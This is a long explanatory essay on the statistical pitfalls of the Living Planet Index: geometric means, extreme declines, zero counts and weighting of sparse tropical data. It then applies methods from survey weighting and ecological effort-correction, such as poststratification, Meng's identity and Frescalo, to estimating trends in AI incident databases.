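The index fell 73% to 0.27 in 2022, or about 2.5% a year for 52 years. For the 2024 edition, Deinet and colleagues give 95% confidence limits of 67% and 78% for the decline. The limits come from recalculating the index 10,000 times with random draws of the species trends, so they measure how much the result depends on which monitored species are drawn. They can't show whether unmonitored species are doing better or worse.

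### Why 73% is not a loss of animals

*The Living Planet Index does not measure abundance* (Puurtinen, Elo and Kotiaho, 2022) gives an example with two populations of 100 animals each. One falls to 10 and the other rises to 190, so the total stays at 200. The LPI method still gives a decline of 56%, because it averages the logarithms of the two changes. These are log₁₀(0.1) = −1 and log₁₀(1.9) = 0.28, which average to −0.36, and 10^−0.36 is 0.44, or 44% of the starting level.

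| Two populations of 100 become | Change in total animals | Change in the index |
|---|---|---|
| 200 and 50 | +25% | 0% |
| 1,000 and 10 | +405% | 0% |
| 190 and 10 | 0% | −56% |
| 136 and 70 | +3% | −2% |

Averaging logs is the same as taking a geometric mean, which treats a doubling and a halving as equal and opposite. But in a population of 100, a doubling adds 100 animals and a halving removes only 50. Puurtinen and colleagues conclude that reading the index as a number of animals gives an answer that is too low, and that the error grows with the variation between populations. In their most worrying example, the last row of the table, the index falls by a little over 2% in a year when the number of animals went up. A decline of that size every year is enough to produce the 68% fall that WWF reported in 2020.

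However, if those two populations swap growth rates the following year, so that the one with 136 animals falls by 30% and the one with 70 grows by 36%, both end up at 95. The total and the index are then both down by 5%. Population growth is multiplicative, so alternating gains of 36% and losses of 30% shrink a population. The index diverges from the total only when the same populations keep growing and the same ones keep shrinking.

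This critique was a comment on an earlier study by Leung and colleagues, who agreed with it in their published reply. They wrote that neither the index nor anything else calculated from its database measures changes in the number of animals, and that the index was never meant to. One study counts nests and another counts fish per net, so the counts cannot be added together. They also pointed out that a total can hide losses. If one species doubles while an equally numerous one dies out, the total is unchanged, but few conservationists would call that stable.

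The index's own team says much the same. Deinet and colleagues list common misreadings, such as the belief that 73% of animals have gone or that 73% of species are declining. Ritchie reports that in the 2026 data, 50% of populations are declining, 43% are increasing and 7% are stable. The average decline can still be 73% if the declines are steeper than the increases, or if they are in groups that the index weights heavily.

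### A few very steep declines

A large average decline can mean that most populations are shrinking or that a few have collapsed. To tell these apart, Leung, Hargreaves and colleagues (2020), in *Clustered versus catastrophic global vertebrate declines*, analyzed 14,700 populations from the LPI's database. Robin Freeman is an author of both the paper and the index. With all populations included, the average decline since 1970 was more than 50%. Without the 354 populations with the steepest declines (2.4% of the total), the index rose slightly. Removing the same share of the fastest-growing populations deepened the decline to 71%.

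So few populations can matter so much because the index chains yearly changes together. Suppose that 99 populations out of 100 are stable in a given year and one loses 98% of its animals. Without the cap, the index falls by 3.8% that year. If some population collapses like this every year, the index is down 86% after 50 years, even though 99% of the populations were stable at any one time. With the cap at tenfold, it is still down 68%.

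Deinet and colleagues, from the index's team, responded by removing the populations with the most extreme trends at both ends. This is a fairer test than removing only the worst results, which would improve any average. Removing 2.5% or 5% at each end made little difference, while removing 10% at each end reduced the decline from 73% to 61%. The team keeps the outliers in the published index because they are valid data and often come from poorly covered regions and species.

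This addresses only the simple removal test in the 2020 study. Leung and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that separated the populations in each of the 57 groups into those with typical trends and those with extreme decline or growth. About 1% of populations belonged to clusters of extreme decline, losing around 98% a year, and 0.4% to clusters of extreme growth. The other 98.6% had almost no overall trend, equivalent to a loss of 1.7% over 50 years.

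Nobody knows how many of the extreme declines are real. They occur mostly in populations with few counts. When Leung and colleagues excluded populations with fewer than ten counts, they removed 52% of the data, and all but two of the extreme clusters disappeared. Some animals may have moved out of the survey area, in which case the species declined less than the counts suggest. But some short records may reflect real collapses, because researchers may stop counting when almost no animals are left. The least monitored places may also have the worst losses.

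Although there was no overall trend, typical populations were clearly declining in three Indo-Pacific groups: land birds, freshwater birds and freshwater mammals. Seven more groups showed steep but less certain declines, and four of those were reptiles and amphibians. These ten groups contained about 20% of the populations and 61% of the strong declines. A single global number hides these declines, as well as differences within a species. Our World in Data gives the example of the black rhino, whose population has fallen by 96% in Tanzania but grown in Botswana.

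### Random fluctuation and sparse records

The ecologist Falko Buschke and colleagues argued in 2021 that chance alone lowers the index. They simulated populations that were equally likely to gain or lose animals each year, and the index fell even though the average population size stayed the same. If one population of 50 gains ten animals and another loses ten, they still have 100 animals between them, but their geometric mean drops by 2%. If every population gained or lost 20% at random each year, the index would fall by 64% in 50 years.

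Real fluctuations may be much smaller than that. *Accounting for random population fluctuations in the Living Planet Index*, a plain-language account of the study, puts them at about 2.5% a year on average. Random gains and losses of that size would lower the index by less than 2% in 50 years, so only populations that fluctuate far more than average could produce a large effect.

Toszogyova, Smyčka and Storch (2024), the harshest critics of the index, defend it on this point in *Mathematical biases in the calculation of the Living Planet Index*. They note that the simulated populations increasingly diverge in size. A few become large, most dwindle, and all eventually die out, so the index should fall. If a population instead fluctuates around a stable level, it recovers after a bad year. A drop from 50 to 40 and a rise back to 50 cancel exactly, so the index stays level. They confirmed this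 with simulations of 500 populations over 50 years.

Critics think chance distorts the index when a population has very few counts. For example, two teams might survey the same stable population of three animals at different times. Both teams count three animals at first, but later one counts five and the other counts one. The errors are equal and opposite, but the counts change by factors of 5/3 and 1/3, which have a geometric mean of about 0.75, so the index shows a decline of about 25% in a population that hasn't changed. Curve fitting would smooth out such errors, but it isn't available for records with fewer than six counts.

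The example works only because both first counts were correct. If first counts are as error-prone as later ones, some teams will go from one animal to three and others from five to three. The four changes then multiply to exactly 1 (5/3 × 1/3 × 3 × 3/5), so there is no bias. Chance errors in sparse records lower the index only if first counts differ from later ones in some way. That could well happen, for instance if people tend to start monitoring where animals are unusually plentiful, but the bias would then come from how sites were selected, not from the index's arithmetic.

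Populations with few counts show steeper declines. Toszogyova and colleagues report that excluding populations with only two counts reduces the index's decline by 14.3%. When Deinet and colleagues excluded records that covered less than five or ten years, the index's final value changed by only 7 and 4 percentage points, respectively. Excluding records with few counts, regardless of how long a period they covered, had a stronger effect.

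McRae, Marconi and colleagues, who produce the index, answered the 2024 critique in *Balancing data treatments with geographic and taxonomic representation*. They argue that the species with few counts may be the ones in trouble, in which case their records belong in the index. They cite research in which trends calculated from only some of the counts often went in the same direction as trends from the full records. This supports using sparse records to tell whether a population is declining, but the index also depends on how fast, and two counts are a poor guide to that.

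### What a zero means

The formula doesn't work when a survey finds no animals, because zero has no logarithm. The LPI team therefore adds 1% of the population's average size to every count in a record that contains a zero. For a population that averages 100, a fall from 100 to zero becomes a fall from 101 to 1, and the cap then limits a one-year change to tenfold. The index recovers if the animals are back the next year, but not if the record ends on the zero.

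Treating a zero count as a real absence is correct if the animals died out and wrong if the surveyors missed them. Toszogyova and colleagues preferred to treat all zeros as missing data. McRae and colleagues object that this erases local extinctions, which the index most needs to detect. In the version of the database they tested, they found 2,964 records with zeros. In 1,387 of these, the zeros came at the start or end of the record, where they are more likely to be real. Removing these zeros raised the index more than removing zeros from the middle of records.

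McRae and colleagues also reran the critics' analysis to see how much each choice contributed to the result. They found that the critics had turned off the tenfold cap, left in duplicate surveys, and split any record with a zero in the middle into two shorter ones, some of which then had too few counts to keep. The table shows the decline from 1970 to 2016 under several versions of the analysis.

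| Treatment of the data | Decline by 2016 |
|---|---|
| LPI method | 62% |
| Zeros treated as missing | 38% |
| Zeros treated as missing, and records with fewer than five counts removed | 25% |
| The same, with the cap on and duplicates removed | 29% |
| The critics' full version, with split records and no cap | 16% |

Every version shows a decline, so the direction doesn't depend on the zeros. But the zeros account for 24 of the 62 percentage points, and the cap, the duplicates and the splitting make a modest difference by comparison. The index's team is right that the critics departed from the published method, but this objection supports less of the headline figure than one might expect.

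A more recent simulation study, *Assessing the sensitivity and robustness of the Living Planet Index*, suggests that zeros matter even more. Cruz-Rodríguez, Mével and colleagues, who include several members of the LPI team, simulated populations that were stable by design. The index stayed level when they deleted data points where the real database has gaps, but declined when they inserted zeros where the real database has zeros. Zeros in the database have also become more common, rising from a small number in the early decades to over 1,000 a year by 1997 and a peak of 3,401 in 2013.

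Cruz-Rodríguez and colleagues warn that continued monitoring can therefore pull the index down as zeros accumulate. Their simulation can't show that the decline is false, because the index should also fall when a real extinction is inserted into a stable population. But it does show that zeros alone are enough to produce a decline, so it matters a great deal which of them are real. For the Canadian index, researchers could check each record and judged that the zeros were probably missed observations. Treating them as missing data made almost no difference to that index, but McRae and colleagues found a larger effect globally.

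### One viper population and the 1970s

The index multiplies each year's change into all later values, so an error in the 1970s persists, and few records exist from that decade. Toszogyova and colleagues found that from 1974 to 1977, a single declining population of the viper *Vipera berus* represented all land reptiles and amphibians in the Palearctic realm, which covers Europe and much of Asia. With those four yearly records, the Palearctic land index ended at 0.826, a decline of 17%. Without them, it ended at 1.721, an increase of 72%.

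Dividing the two values gives 0.48, so four observations of one snake population cut every later value of a continental index by about half. The effect is this large because reptiles and amphibians have a weight of 0.316 on land in the Palearctic, and at that weight a tenfold fall multiplies the index by 10^−0.316, or 0.48.

The example is less damaging than it looks because, McRae and colleagues reply, the published index has excluded this population since 2020, as the team routinely checks for populations with too much influence. Toszogyova and colleagues acknowledged the exclusion, but they argue that other groups still start with one, two or three populations, and that new data will rarely reach back to the 1970s.

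McRae and colleagues recalculated the index from later starting years to test whether the early data drive the global result. The average decline was 2.5% a year from 1970, 2.7% from 1980, 2.8% from 1990 and 2.5% from 2000. Removing the 1970s data didn't shrink the decline, so a few bad records from that decade don't explain it. This is the team's most convincing reply, but it doesn't rule out the same problem in a regional index that starts with very few populations. It also doesn't address the zeros, most of which come later.

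### How much sparse tropical data matter

Weighting affects the headline figure more than any other choice. *The Diversity-Weighted Living Planet Index* (McRae, Deinet and Freeman, 2017) introduced the current weights and compared the results for 1970 to 2012. The weighted index fell by 58% and the unweighted one by 20%. Without weights, the index mostly describes the birds and mammals of Europe and North America, where monitoring is good and many populations are recovering. Weighting gives tropical species a share of the index in proportion to their number, but that share is based on relatively few records.

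Any rule that removes low-quality records makes this problem worse. McRae and colleagues applied the critics' filters to the land populations in the database and counted the populations that remained.

| Realm | Land populations before | After | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearctic (North America) | 3,050 | 2,396 | 21% |
| Palearctic | 2,267 | 1,853 | 18% |
| Afrotropical | 1,011 | 435 | 57% |
| Indo-Pacific | 828 | 333 | 60% |
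| Neotropical | 811 | 172 | 79% |

The Neotropics have the largest weight of any land realm, so the 172 populations left there after filtering count for more than the 2,396 in North America. With the filters applied, the land index shows an increase instead of a decline. The filters also remove a study of 42 species of African savanna raptors, which found declines over 20 to 40 years and has two data points per record.

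Toszogyova and colleagues had suggested that the weights would compensate for the lost coverage. McRae and colleagues respond that weights can't replace lost data and may magnify the problem, because each remaining population must represent more species. They are right, but the same argument applies to the published index, which even before any filtering has fewer than a third as many land populations from the Neotropics as from North America.

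The critics and the index's compilers disagree about whether to accept poorer records in exchange for more representative coverage, which the compilers favor. Nobody can settle this from the database alone, because there is no complete count of tropical vertebrates to compare it with. McRae and colleagues acknowledge this and note that the index could overstate or understate the decline. Some ecologists suspect that the true decline is steeper than the index suggests, because many of the monitored populations live in protected areas.

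In *The utility of the Living Planet Index as a policy tool*, McRae, Cornford and colleagues call the uneven coverage arguably the main limit on the index's robustness, and say that the weighting isn't a perfect solution. But they defend the geometric mean because it responds when populations start to shrink, well before a species is at risk of extinction.

### Agreement on the losses

The two sides agree that the index is not a count of lost animals, that about half of the monitored populations are not declining, and that the result is sensitive to extreme trends and zeros. They disagree about how large the average decline is and which records to trust. *Navigating methodological decisions*, a study of the Canadian index, reports no clear consensus among researchers on how to handle zeros, short records and outliers, how to set weights, or which starting year to choose.

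None of the critics thinks wildlife is doing fine. Puurtinen and colleagues say their point about abundance isn't evidence that nature is safe, and cite rising extinction risk among mammals, birds, amphibians, corals and cycads, which the International Union for Conservation of Nature assesses without the LPI. Toszogyova and colleagues write that their findings call for better measures and don't imply that populations are unchanged. In *All is not lost for biodiversity*, a popular summary of the 2020 study, Leung and Hargreaves note that 17.5% of the groups showed widespread decline, and that roughly 15% of populations were strongly declining even in the largely stable groups. They write that these losses look small only next to the much larger figure in the headlines.

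WWF's *Living Planet Report 2026* (2026) makes a similar case using extinction risk, the loss of original biodiversity and the documented rate of extinctions, which all point in the same direction as the LPI. This is good evidence that biodiversity is declining, but it can't confirm the LPI's 73% figure, because these indicators measure other things. Readers of AI incident totals also need to distinguish a trend's direction from its size, since the direction can be right even when the size is badly wrong.

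### Where the comparison with AI incidents stops

Extra records affect the LPI and the AIID's yearly total differently. The LPI averages changes within populations, so if ZSL found another 35,803 populations with the same mix of trends, the index would still show a 73% decline. New records change the index only if they differ from the old ones, as in 2024, when additional African data made that region's trend more negative, or if they contain more zeros. The AIID's total is a count, so if its editors found twice as many of a year's incidents, that year's total would double, even if the new incidents were exactly like the old ones.

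The LPI's method of averaging yearly changes would not correct AI incident counts for changes in reporting effort, because it relies on each population's counts being comparable from year to year. Applied to AI incidents, the method would calculate a yearly change for each stratum, such as one country and sector, and then average the changes. If the recording probability doubled in every stratum while incidents stayed flat, each stratum would show a doubling, and so would the average. Averaging ratios does protect against a change in the number of strata.

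Averaging incident trends across countries with a geometric mean would bring in the LPI's weaknesses. Suppose one country goes from 300 entries to 330 and another from 2 to 8. The total rises by 12%, from 302 to 338, but the geometric mean rises by 110%, almost entirely because of the second country's six additional entries. Many countries have no entries at all in some years, and these zeros would cause at least as much trouble as they do in wildlife data. The LPI's team at least tries to enter a zero only when somebody surveyed the site and found nothing, which the editors of an opportunistic database like the AIID can't do.

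The LPI's problems with selection, weights and baselines can also distort a global trend in AI incidents, which depends on which countries and sectors have usable records, how much weight each gets, and whether the first year was typical. Opportunistic records such as birdwatchers' sightings, which the LPI mostly doesn't use, are a closer model for changes in recording effort. Ecologists who use these records have to estimate how much effort went into looking before they can draw conclusions about the birds.

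## Weighting regions and sectors that are poorly recorded

If a database misses most incidents in some countries, an analyst can give each entry from those countries more weight, much as the Living Planet Index gives extra weight to groups with many species. This can correct an uneven mix of regions, but it can't correct for a change in recording effort unless the analyst knows how large the change was. A poor guess can make a false trend worse.

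### Two ways to set the weights

Survey researchers developed two standard methods, which Boyd, Stewart and Pescott, in *Descriptive inference using large, unrepresentative nonprobability samples*, explain to ecologists. *Inverse-probability weighting* starts from the chance *p* that a case enters the data, and gives the case a weight of 1/*p*. If a database records 5% of a country's incidents, each entry stands for 20 incidents. If it records 40%, each entry stands for 2.5. With *n*ⱼ entries from stratum *j* and a recording probability of *p*ⱼ there, the estimated total is

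incidents = *n*₁/*p*₁ + *n*₂/*p*₂ + …

In a designed survey, the researchers set *p* themselves. For wildlife sightings or AI incidents, somebody has to estimate it.

*Poststratification* uses the size of each stratum instead. If stratum *j* contains *N*ⱼ units and *n*ⱼ of them are in the data, each of those *n*ⱼ units gets a weight of *N*ⱼ/*n*ⱼ. Suppose a country has 1,000 upland and 1,000 lowland map squares. Botanists visit 100 upland squares and find heather in 60, then visit 500 lowland squares and find it in 100. Heather grows in 160 of the 600 visited squares, or 27%. Giving each visited upland square a weight of 10 and each visited lowland square a weight of 2 raises the estimate to (60 × 10 + 100 × 2) / 2,000, or 40%.

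Both methods assume that the recorded cases in a stratum resemble the unrecorded ones. If the botanists chose upland squares because they had heard heather grew there, 60% is too high for the uplands as a whole, and the large upland weight carries that error into the national figure.

In *Treating gaps and biases in biodiversity data as a missing data problem*, Bowler, Boyd and colleagues sort gaps in wildlife records by cause. Some gaps have nothing to do with the wildlife, such as those left when a volunteer retires, and these make an estimate noisier without biasing it. Others depend on something the analyst can measure and adjust for, such as altitude. The gaps that are hardest to correct depend on the missing values themselves or on a cause that nobody has measured, and ordinary weighting doesn't remove the bias they create.

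AI incident databases have many gaps of this hardest kind. Newspapers are more likely to cover a death than a minor harm in the same country and sector. An analyst who estimated the recording probability from deaths would set it too high for other harms, and so underestimate the total.

Poststratification also requires knowing the size of each group. Ecologists know how many map squares a country has, but the number of AI incidents in Brazil is what the analyst is trying to find out. The method therefore can't produce a count of incidents, though it can help estimate a trend if recording is steady.

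### Why a large database can be worth less than a small sample

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, showed how little the size of a biased dataset helps. For any set of records, random or not,

average in the data − true average = *ρ* × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × *σ*

Here *f* is the share of all cases that are in the data, *σ* is the standard deviation across all cases, and *ρ* is the correlation between a case's value and whether it is in the data. In a random sample, *ρ* is close to zero. The formula is exact and needs no assumptions about how people collected the data, as long as the recorded values are correct. But nobody can calculate *ρ* from the data alone, because the calculation also requires the values of the unrecorded cases.

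Meng's main example is the 2016 US presidential election. Suppose 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, tell pollsters how they will vote. Half of all eligible voters support Donald Trump, but only 0.95% of his supporters respond, against 1.05% of everyone else. This difference makes *ρ* about −0.005, so the error in his estimated support is −0.005 × √99 × 0.5, or about −2.5 percentage points. A random sample of 400 people would typically miss by the same amount.

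The same arithmetic applies to the mix of AI incidents. Suppose that 2,000 out of 10,000 incidents involve deepfakes, and that a database records 10% of these but 5% of the rest. It then has 200 deepfake entries and 400 others, so deepfakes appear to make up a third of incidents instead of a fifth. A random sample of nine incidents would typically estimate the share of deepfakes as accurately as these 600 entries. If the editors doubled both recording rates, the database would have 1,200 entries, and a third would still be deepfakes.

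The error in a trend also depends on how the bias changes over time. *How to reduce sampling error in species population monitoring* (Boyd, Jarvis and Meng, 2026) applies the identity to indices that combine many species. If the sites that people visit have 20% more birds than the average site in the first period and 50% more in the second, the index rises by 25% (1.5 / 1.2) even though the number of birds hasn't changed.

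Their analysis accounts for sites that nobody visited, but not for animals that a surveyor failed to notice. AI incident databases have both problems. Editors can't visit a country and count its incidents as a surveyor counts birds along a path, so they miss incidents even in the countries they cover best.

### A test against a known trend

Ecologists can seldom check whether weighting improved their estimate of a trend, because they rarely know the true trend. Heather in Britain is an exception. Boyd and colleagues combined satellite-based maps with botanical records to work out which of about 230,000 one-kilometre squares contained it. Between 1987–1999 and 2010–2019, the share of squares with heather fell by 4.7 percentage points. The team then tried to recover this decline from volunteers' records alone. The volunteers covered 43% of squares in the first period and 62% in the second,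 and both times they visited too few of the squares with heather.

Meng's identity gives an estimate of how much this could distort the trend. The correlation *ρ* was −0.115 in the first period and −0.057 in the second. If *σ* is 0.5, its maximum for a yes-or-no question, the raw records understate heather by 6.6 points in the first period and 2.2 points in the second. The error shrank because the volunteers had improved their coverage, and this adds 4.4 points to the trend, which hides nearly all of heather's decline.

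The team adjusted the records for altitude and protected land with six methods, including both kinds of weighting. Every method gave a more accurate trend than the raw records, but none came close to the true decline, and none of the 95% intervals included it. After the adjustment, a small negative correlation remained in the first period and a small positive one in the second, so the remaining errors added up in the trend instead of canceling.

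The choice of variables mattered more than the choice of method. An earlier version of the study adjusted for a wider range of variables, and its estimates for the second period were generally worse than the raw average. The variables also mattered when Bowler and colleagues simulated 400 sites where habitat quality affected both the number of animals and the chance of a visit. Weighting reduced the bias more than discarding surplus records or filling gaps with a model's predictions, but all the methods did worse when the analyst had only a rough measure of habitat quality.

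In *Using causal diagrams and superpopulation models to correct geographic biases*, Boyd, Botham and colleagues (2025) choose variables with the help of experts, who draw a diagram of what affects the animals and what affects where people look. They then adjust for variables that account for the link between the two. In simulations, adjusting for the right variables removed the bias when they were measured exactly and reduced it when they were measured imprecisely. For AI incidents, smartphone ownership might be such a variable, since it exposes more people to deepfake scams and makes the scams easier to report.

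### When recording improves in one region

Suppose regions A and B each have 1,000 incidents a year for two years. A database records 40% of A's incidents in both years, but the share of B's that it records rises from 1% to 5%. A has 400 entries each year, and B goes from 10 to 50. The total rises from 410 to 450, or about 10%, although the number of incidents hasn't changed.

An analyst who wants to stop A from dominating the result might give the two regions equal weight in a geometric index. A's entries are flat and B's grow fivefold, so the index is √(1 × 5) = 2.24, a rise of 124%. The false increase is now twelve times as large, because equal weighting gives the change in B's recording more influence on the index.

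Inverse-probability weighting gives the right answer if the analyst knows the true recording probabilities. The estimate is 400/0.40 + 10/0.01 = 2,000 incidents for year 1 and 400/0.40 + 50/0.05 = 2,000 for year 2. The next table shows what happens when the analyst knows the recording probability for A but has to guess it for B.

| Guess for B's recording probability | Estimated total, year 1 | Estimated total, year 2 | Apparent change |
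|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, then 5% (correct) | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0% |
| 2% in both years | 1,500 | 3,500 | +133% |
| 1%, then 3% | 2,000 | 2,667 | +33% |
| 1%, then 10% | 2,000 | 1,500 | −25% |
| 2%, then 10% | 1,500 | 1,500 | 0% |

An analyst who assumes steady recording gets an even larger false increase than the geometric index gives, and one who overestimates the improvement gets a false decline. In the last row, both guesses are twice the true value, but the trend is right because the analyst correctly assumed a fivefold improvement. For estimating a trend, knowing how much recording changed matters more than knowing how complete it was in any one year.

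Even with the correct probabilities, the estimate is noisy. Each of B's ten entries in year 1 stands for 100 incidents, and chance typically shifts the number of entries by about three, which moves the estimated total by about 16%, compared with 4% for the raw count. Meng warns that such estimates are also very sensitive to errors in small probabilities. If the analyst assumes that 0.5% of B's incidents are recorded instead of 1%, the estimate for year 1 rises by 1,000 incidents. Analysts can cap the largest weights or merge small strata, but both bring back some of the bias that the weights are meant to remove.

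### Strata and weights for AI incidents

AI incidents would need strata based at least on where the harm occurred, the language of the local press and the type of harm. Ten regions and eight types of harm alone make 80 strata. The AIID's 362 incidents for 2025 would average fewer than five per stratum, and many strata would be empty. Two language groups and three types of harm make only six strata, with an average of about 60 incidents each, but each stratum would mix countries whose incidents have very different chances of being recorded.

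Bowler and colleagues describe a compromise called multilevel regression with poststratification, in which a model estimates strata with few records partly from the data in fuller ones. This reduces noise, but it also pulls the estimate for a poorly recorded country toward those of better-recorded countries, even if the countries are not alike.

Somebody would also have to assign each incident to a stratum, and a deepfake that circulates in thirty countries doesn't clearly belong to any one region.

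If recording stays steady within each region, an analyst can estimate the overall trend without knowing any recording probabilities:

growth in incidents = *s*₁*r*₁ + *s*₂*r*₂ + …

Here *s*ⱼ is a region's share of all incidents in the first year and *r*ⱼ is the factor by which its entries grew. In the earlier example where use tripled in the poorly recorded region, incidents doubled but entries rose by only 18%. If each region starts with half of the incidents, the formula correctly gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. If the analyst wrongly assumes that the poorly recorded region started with 30%, the result is 1.6, which is still much closer to 2 than the raw count's 1.18.

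Nobody knows the regions' shares of incidents, but published estimates of AI use by country could stand in for them. Microsoft's AI diffusion reports estimate the share of each country's working-age population that uses generative AI, based largely on data from Microsoft's own products. These estimates count occasional and heavy users equally. The Anthropic Economic Index reports where people use AI based on conversations rather than users, but it covers only Anthropic's Claude models, which the company doesn't offer in China.

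Either source could provide rough weights for chatbot harms, but both are less suitable for wrongful arrests or unfair credit scores, because the people harmed may never use AI themselves. Harm rates probably also differ between regions because, as Iradukunda points out, models tend to be less safe in languages with little training data. If a region has 30% of AI use and each use there is twice as risky as elsewhere, its share of incidents is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.7), or 46%.

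An analyst can't tell from data on use how recording changed. The analyst could assume that regions A and B have the same harm rate and infer B's recording probability from how few entries it has per user. If the regions use AI equally and the analyst knows that the database records 40% of A's incidents, this gives the correct 1% and 5% for B. But the analyst would get the same percentages if B's incidents had really increased fivefold and recording had stayed at 1%. The method estimates B's incidents by applying A's harm rate to B's use, so B's entries don't affect the estimate.

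The right weights also depend on the question. The UK's bat monitoring scheme weights England, Scotland and Wales by their area of non-upland land relative to the number of sites surveyed. It doesn't do this for the serotine bat, which lives only in southern England. Similarly, weights based on worldwide AI use make little sense for robotaxis, which operate in relatively few cities. To estimate how many incidents occur worldwide, an analyst should weight regions by their share of incidents. Equal weights are better for describing the typical country.

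### Regions with no entries

Weighting cannot correct for a region with no entries. Zero multiplied by any weight is still zero, so the region counts as having no incidents, and calculating a poststratification weight would require dividing by zero. In Bowler and colleagues' simulation, poststratification did worse when few sites had been visited, because some habitats had no records to weight.

An analyst can report a range instead. Suppose the regions with usable records had 80% of the world's incidents in the first year, and incidents there have since grown by 20%. Suppose also that the change in the other regions could be anything from a halving to a tripling. Total incidents then grew by between 6% (0.8 × 1.2 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1.06) and 56% (0.8 × 1.2 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.56). The total fell only if incidents in the other regions dropped by more than 80%. Readers can judge how likely that is, although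 the 80% starting share is also an assumption.

Ranges also help when a region has entries but its recording probability is uncertain. If the analyst knows only that the database recorded between 1% and 5% of B's incidents in each year, the total for A and B was between 1,200 and 2,000 in year 1 and between 2,000 and 6,000 in year 2. Anything from no change to a fivefold rise is possible. A regulator can't do much with such a wide range, but a single figure of +124% would be more precise than the data justify.

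Analysts can also check a trend by leaving out one region at a time. The Living Planet Index's team does this with species and populations, and McRae and colleagues call it jack-knifing. In the two-region example, entries stay at 400 without B and rise from 10 to 50 without A. The whole increase therefore comes from B, and the analyst should find out whether recording changed there. The same check works on the AIID, whose intake rose by 36% between two three-month periods in 2026. Without the 15 or more entries from Kosovo, the rise is at most 22%, assuming the earlier period had none.

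This check shows which regions drive a trend, but it can't show whether incidents there really increased. It also misses changes that affect every region at once, such as AIM's switch to language models.

### Checking coverage before claiming a trend

*ROBITT* (Boyd, Powney and colleagues, 2022) gives ecologists 17 questions to work through when they estimate a trend. Researchers first define the places, years and species they want to draw conclusions about. They then check whether their records represent all of these and whether coverage stayed the same over time. If the records come from one place in the first decade and another in the next, a difference between the places can look like a change over time.

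When coverage is uneven, researchers can thin out the records, model the bias or narrow their claims. If they can't judge how representative the records are, Boyd and colleagues advise them to describe the data without drawing wider conclusions. Such checks are still unfamiliar to many ecologists. In *Elevating the importance of Risk of Bias assessment for ecology and evolution*, Culina, Foster and colleagues surveyed 232 ecologists and evolutionary biologists with experience combining evidence from many studies. Only 28 knew the concept of risk of bias.

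The questions also apply to AI incidents, with types of harm in place of species and sectors in place of habitats. The AIID's yearly total has poor coverage and consistency as a measure of worldwide incidents, because the database leans toward English-language media and Atherton searched the Balkan press only temporarily. A count of wrongful arrests in the United States, drawn from the same newspapers every year, would be more consistent but would cover only one harm in one country.

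## Measuring reporting effort with a comparison series

To correct a trend, an analyst has to know how much recording effort changed, but nobody logs the hours that AIID contributors spend reading the news. Wildlife recorders seldom logged their hours either, so ecologists estimate effort from the same people's records of other species. If records of all the common beetles in a county double, more people have probably gone looking for beetles. A rare beetle whose records also doubled is probably no more common than before. The common beetles' records are a *comparison series*, a second count that shows how recording effort changed.

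### Reporting rates, list lengths and target groups

The simplest correction is the *reporting rate*, the number of records of one species divided by the number of records of all species. If birdwatchers submit 200 heron records out of 10,000 one year and 300 out of 15,000 the next, heron records rise 50% but the reporting rate stays at 2%. When records include a date and place, ecologists often instead use the share of visits on which somebody recorded a heron.

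A species' reporting rate can change because the number of records of other species changes. If the birdwatchers start logging pigeons, which they used to ignore, and this adds 5,000 records in the second year, the heron's rate drops by a quarter, to 1.5%, which looks like a decline in herons.

The OECD's comparison of AIM's incidents with AI-related news is also a reporting rate, and it depends just as much on the denominator. The news service that supplies the OECD covers every subject. If AIM's incidents and AI news both grew by 50% while the total number of articles stayed the same, incidents would be flat as a share of AI news but up 50% as a share of all news.

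*List length* analysis uses the number of species an observer recorded on one visit as a measure of effort. A list of 30 birds suggests a long and careful search, while a list of two suggests a casual sighting. Szabo, Vesk and colleagues (2010) applied the method to Australian birds in *Regional avian species declines estimated from volunteer-collected long-term data using List Length Analysis*. They modeled the chance that a list includes a given species as a function of the year and the list's length.

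Suppose observers record a heron on 40% of long lists and 5% of short ones, every year. If long lists drop from half of all lists to a fifth, the share of lists with a heron falls from 22.5% to 12%, which looks like a decline in herons. Comparing long lists only with long lists, and short with short, shows no change. AI incident databases have no good equivalent of list length, because a submission to the AIID is usually a single article. An analyst could treat everything that one contributor submits in a week as a list, but could then mistake a week with many harms for a week of high reporting effort.

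A *target-group* comparison restricts the denominator to species that the same people look for in the same way. For example, moth records give a reasonable idea of how much moth trapping took place, but they are a poor guide to how many people were watching herons. *Sample selection bias and presence-only distribution models* (Phillips, Dudík and colleagues, 2009) used this idea to correct maps of where species live. For AI incidents, it would mean comparing voice-cloning scams with other online fraud covered by the same outlets rather than with robotaxi crashes.

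### How Frescalo works

The ecologist Mark Hill introduced Frescalo in *Local frequency as a key to interpreting species occurrence data when recording effort is not known* (2012). The method uses many common species at once to estimate recording effort in each place and period.

The analyst first gives each map square a neighborhood of perhaps 100 nearby squares with similar vegetation or wildlife. For each species, the analyst then calculates the local frequency *f*, the share of squares in the neighborhood with at least one record of that species. Nearer or more similar squares count for more.

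Next comes a correction for neighborhoods where people have recorded too little. The analyst calculates

*φ* = (sum of *f*²) / (sum of *f*)

which is an average frequency that gives common species more weight. Hill assumed that *φ* would be about the same everywhere if every neighborhood were equally well recorded, and used a standard value of 0.74. If *φ* is lower than this, the analyst replaces each *f* with 1 − (1 − *f*)^*α*, and picks the *α* that brings *φ* up to the standard. For example, a neighborhood with only three species, at frequencies of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, has a *φ* of 0.62. An *α* of about 1.64 raises the frequencies to 0.93, 0.68 and 0.31, and *φ* to 0.74.

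The most common species in each neighborhood then become its benchmarks. By default, the number of benchmarks is roughly a quarter of the number of species the analyst expects in a square. Recording effort in a square is estimated by *s*, the share of its benchmark species that people recorded in a given period. If ten benchmark plants should grow in a square and botanists recorded four of them in the 1990s, *s* is 0.4.

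Finally, the analyst estimates a time factor *x* for the species of interest in each period. The predicted chance of a record in a square is

1 − (1 − *s* × *f*)^*x*

and the analyst chooses *x* so that the predicted number of squares with records matches the actual number. Suppose a plant has a corrected frequency of 0.5 in each of 100 squares, and *s* rises from 0.4 to 0.6. If the plant had kept pace with the benchmarks, botanists would have recorded it in 20 squares and then 30. If they recorded it in 20 and then 42, *x* goes from 1 to 1.53.

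Dividing the plant's 2.1-fold rise by the 1.5-fold rise in effort would give 1.4. Frescalo's estimate is higher because a square counts only once however many plants grow in it, so further increases become harder to detect as the plant occupies more squares.

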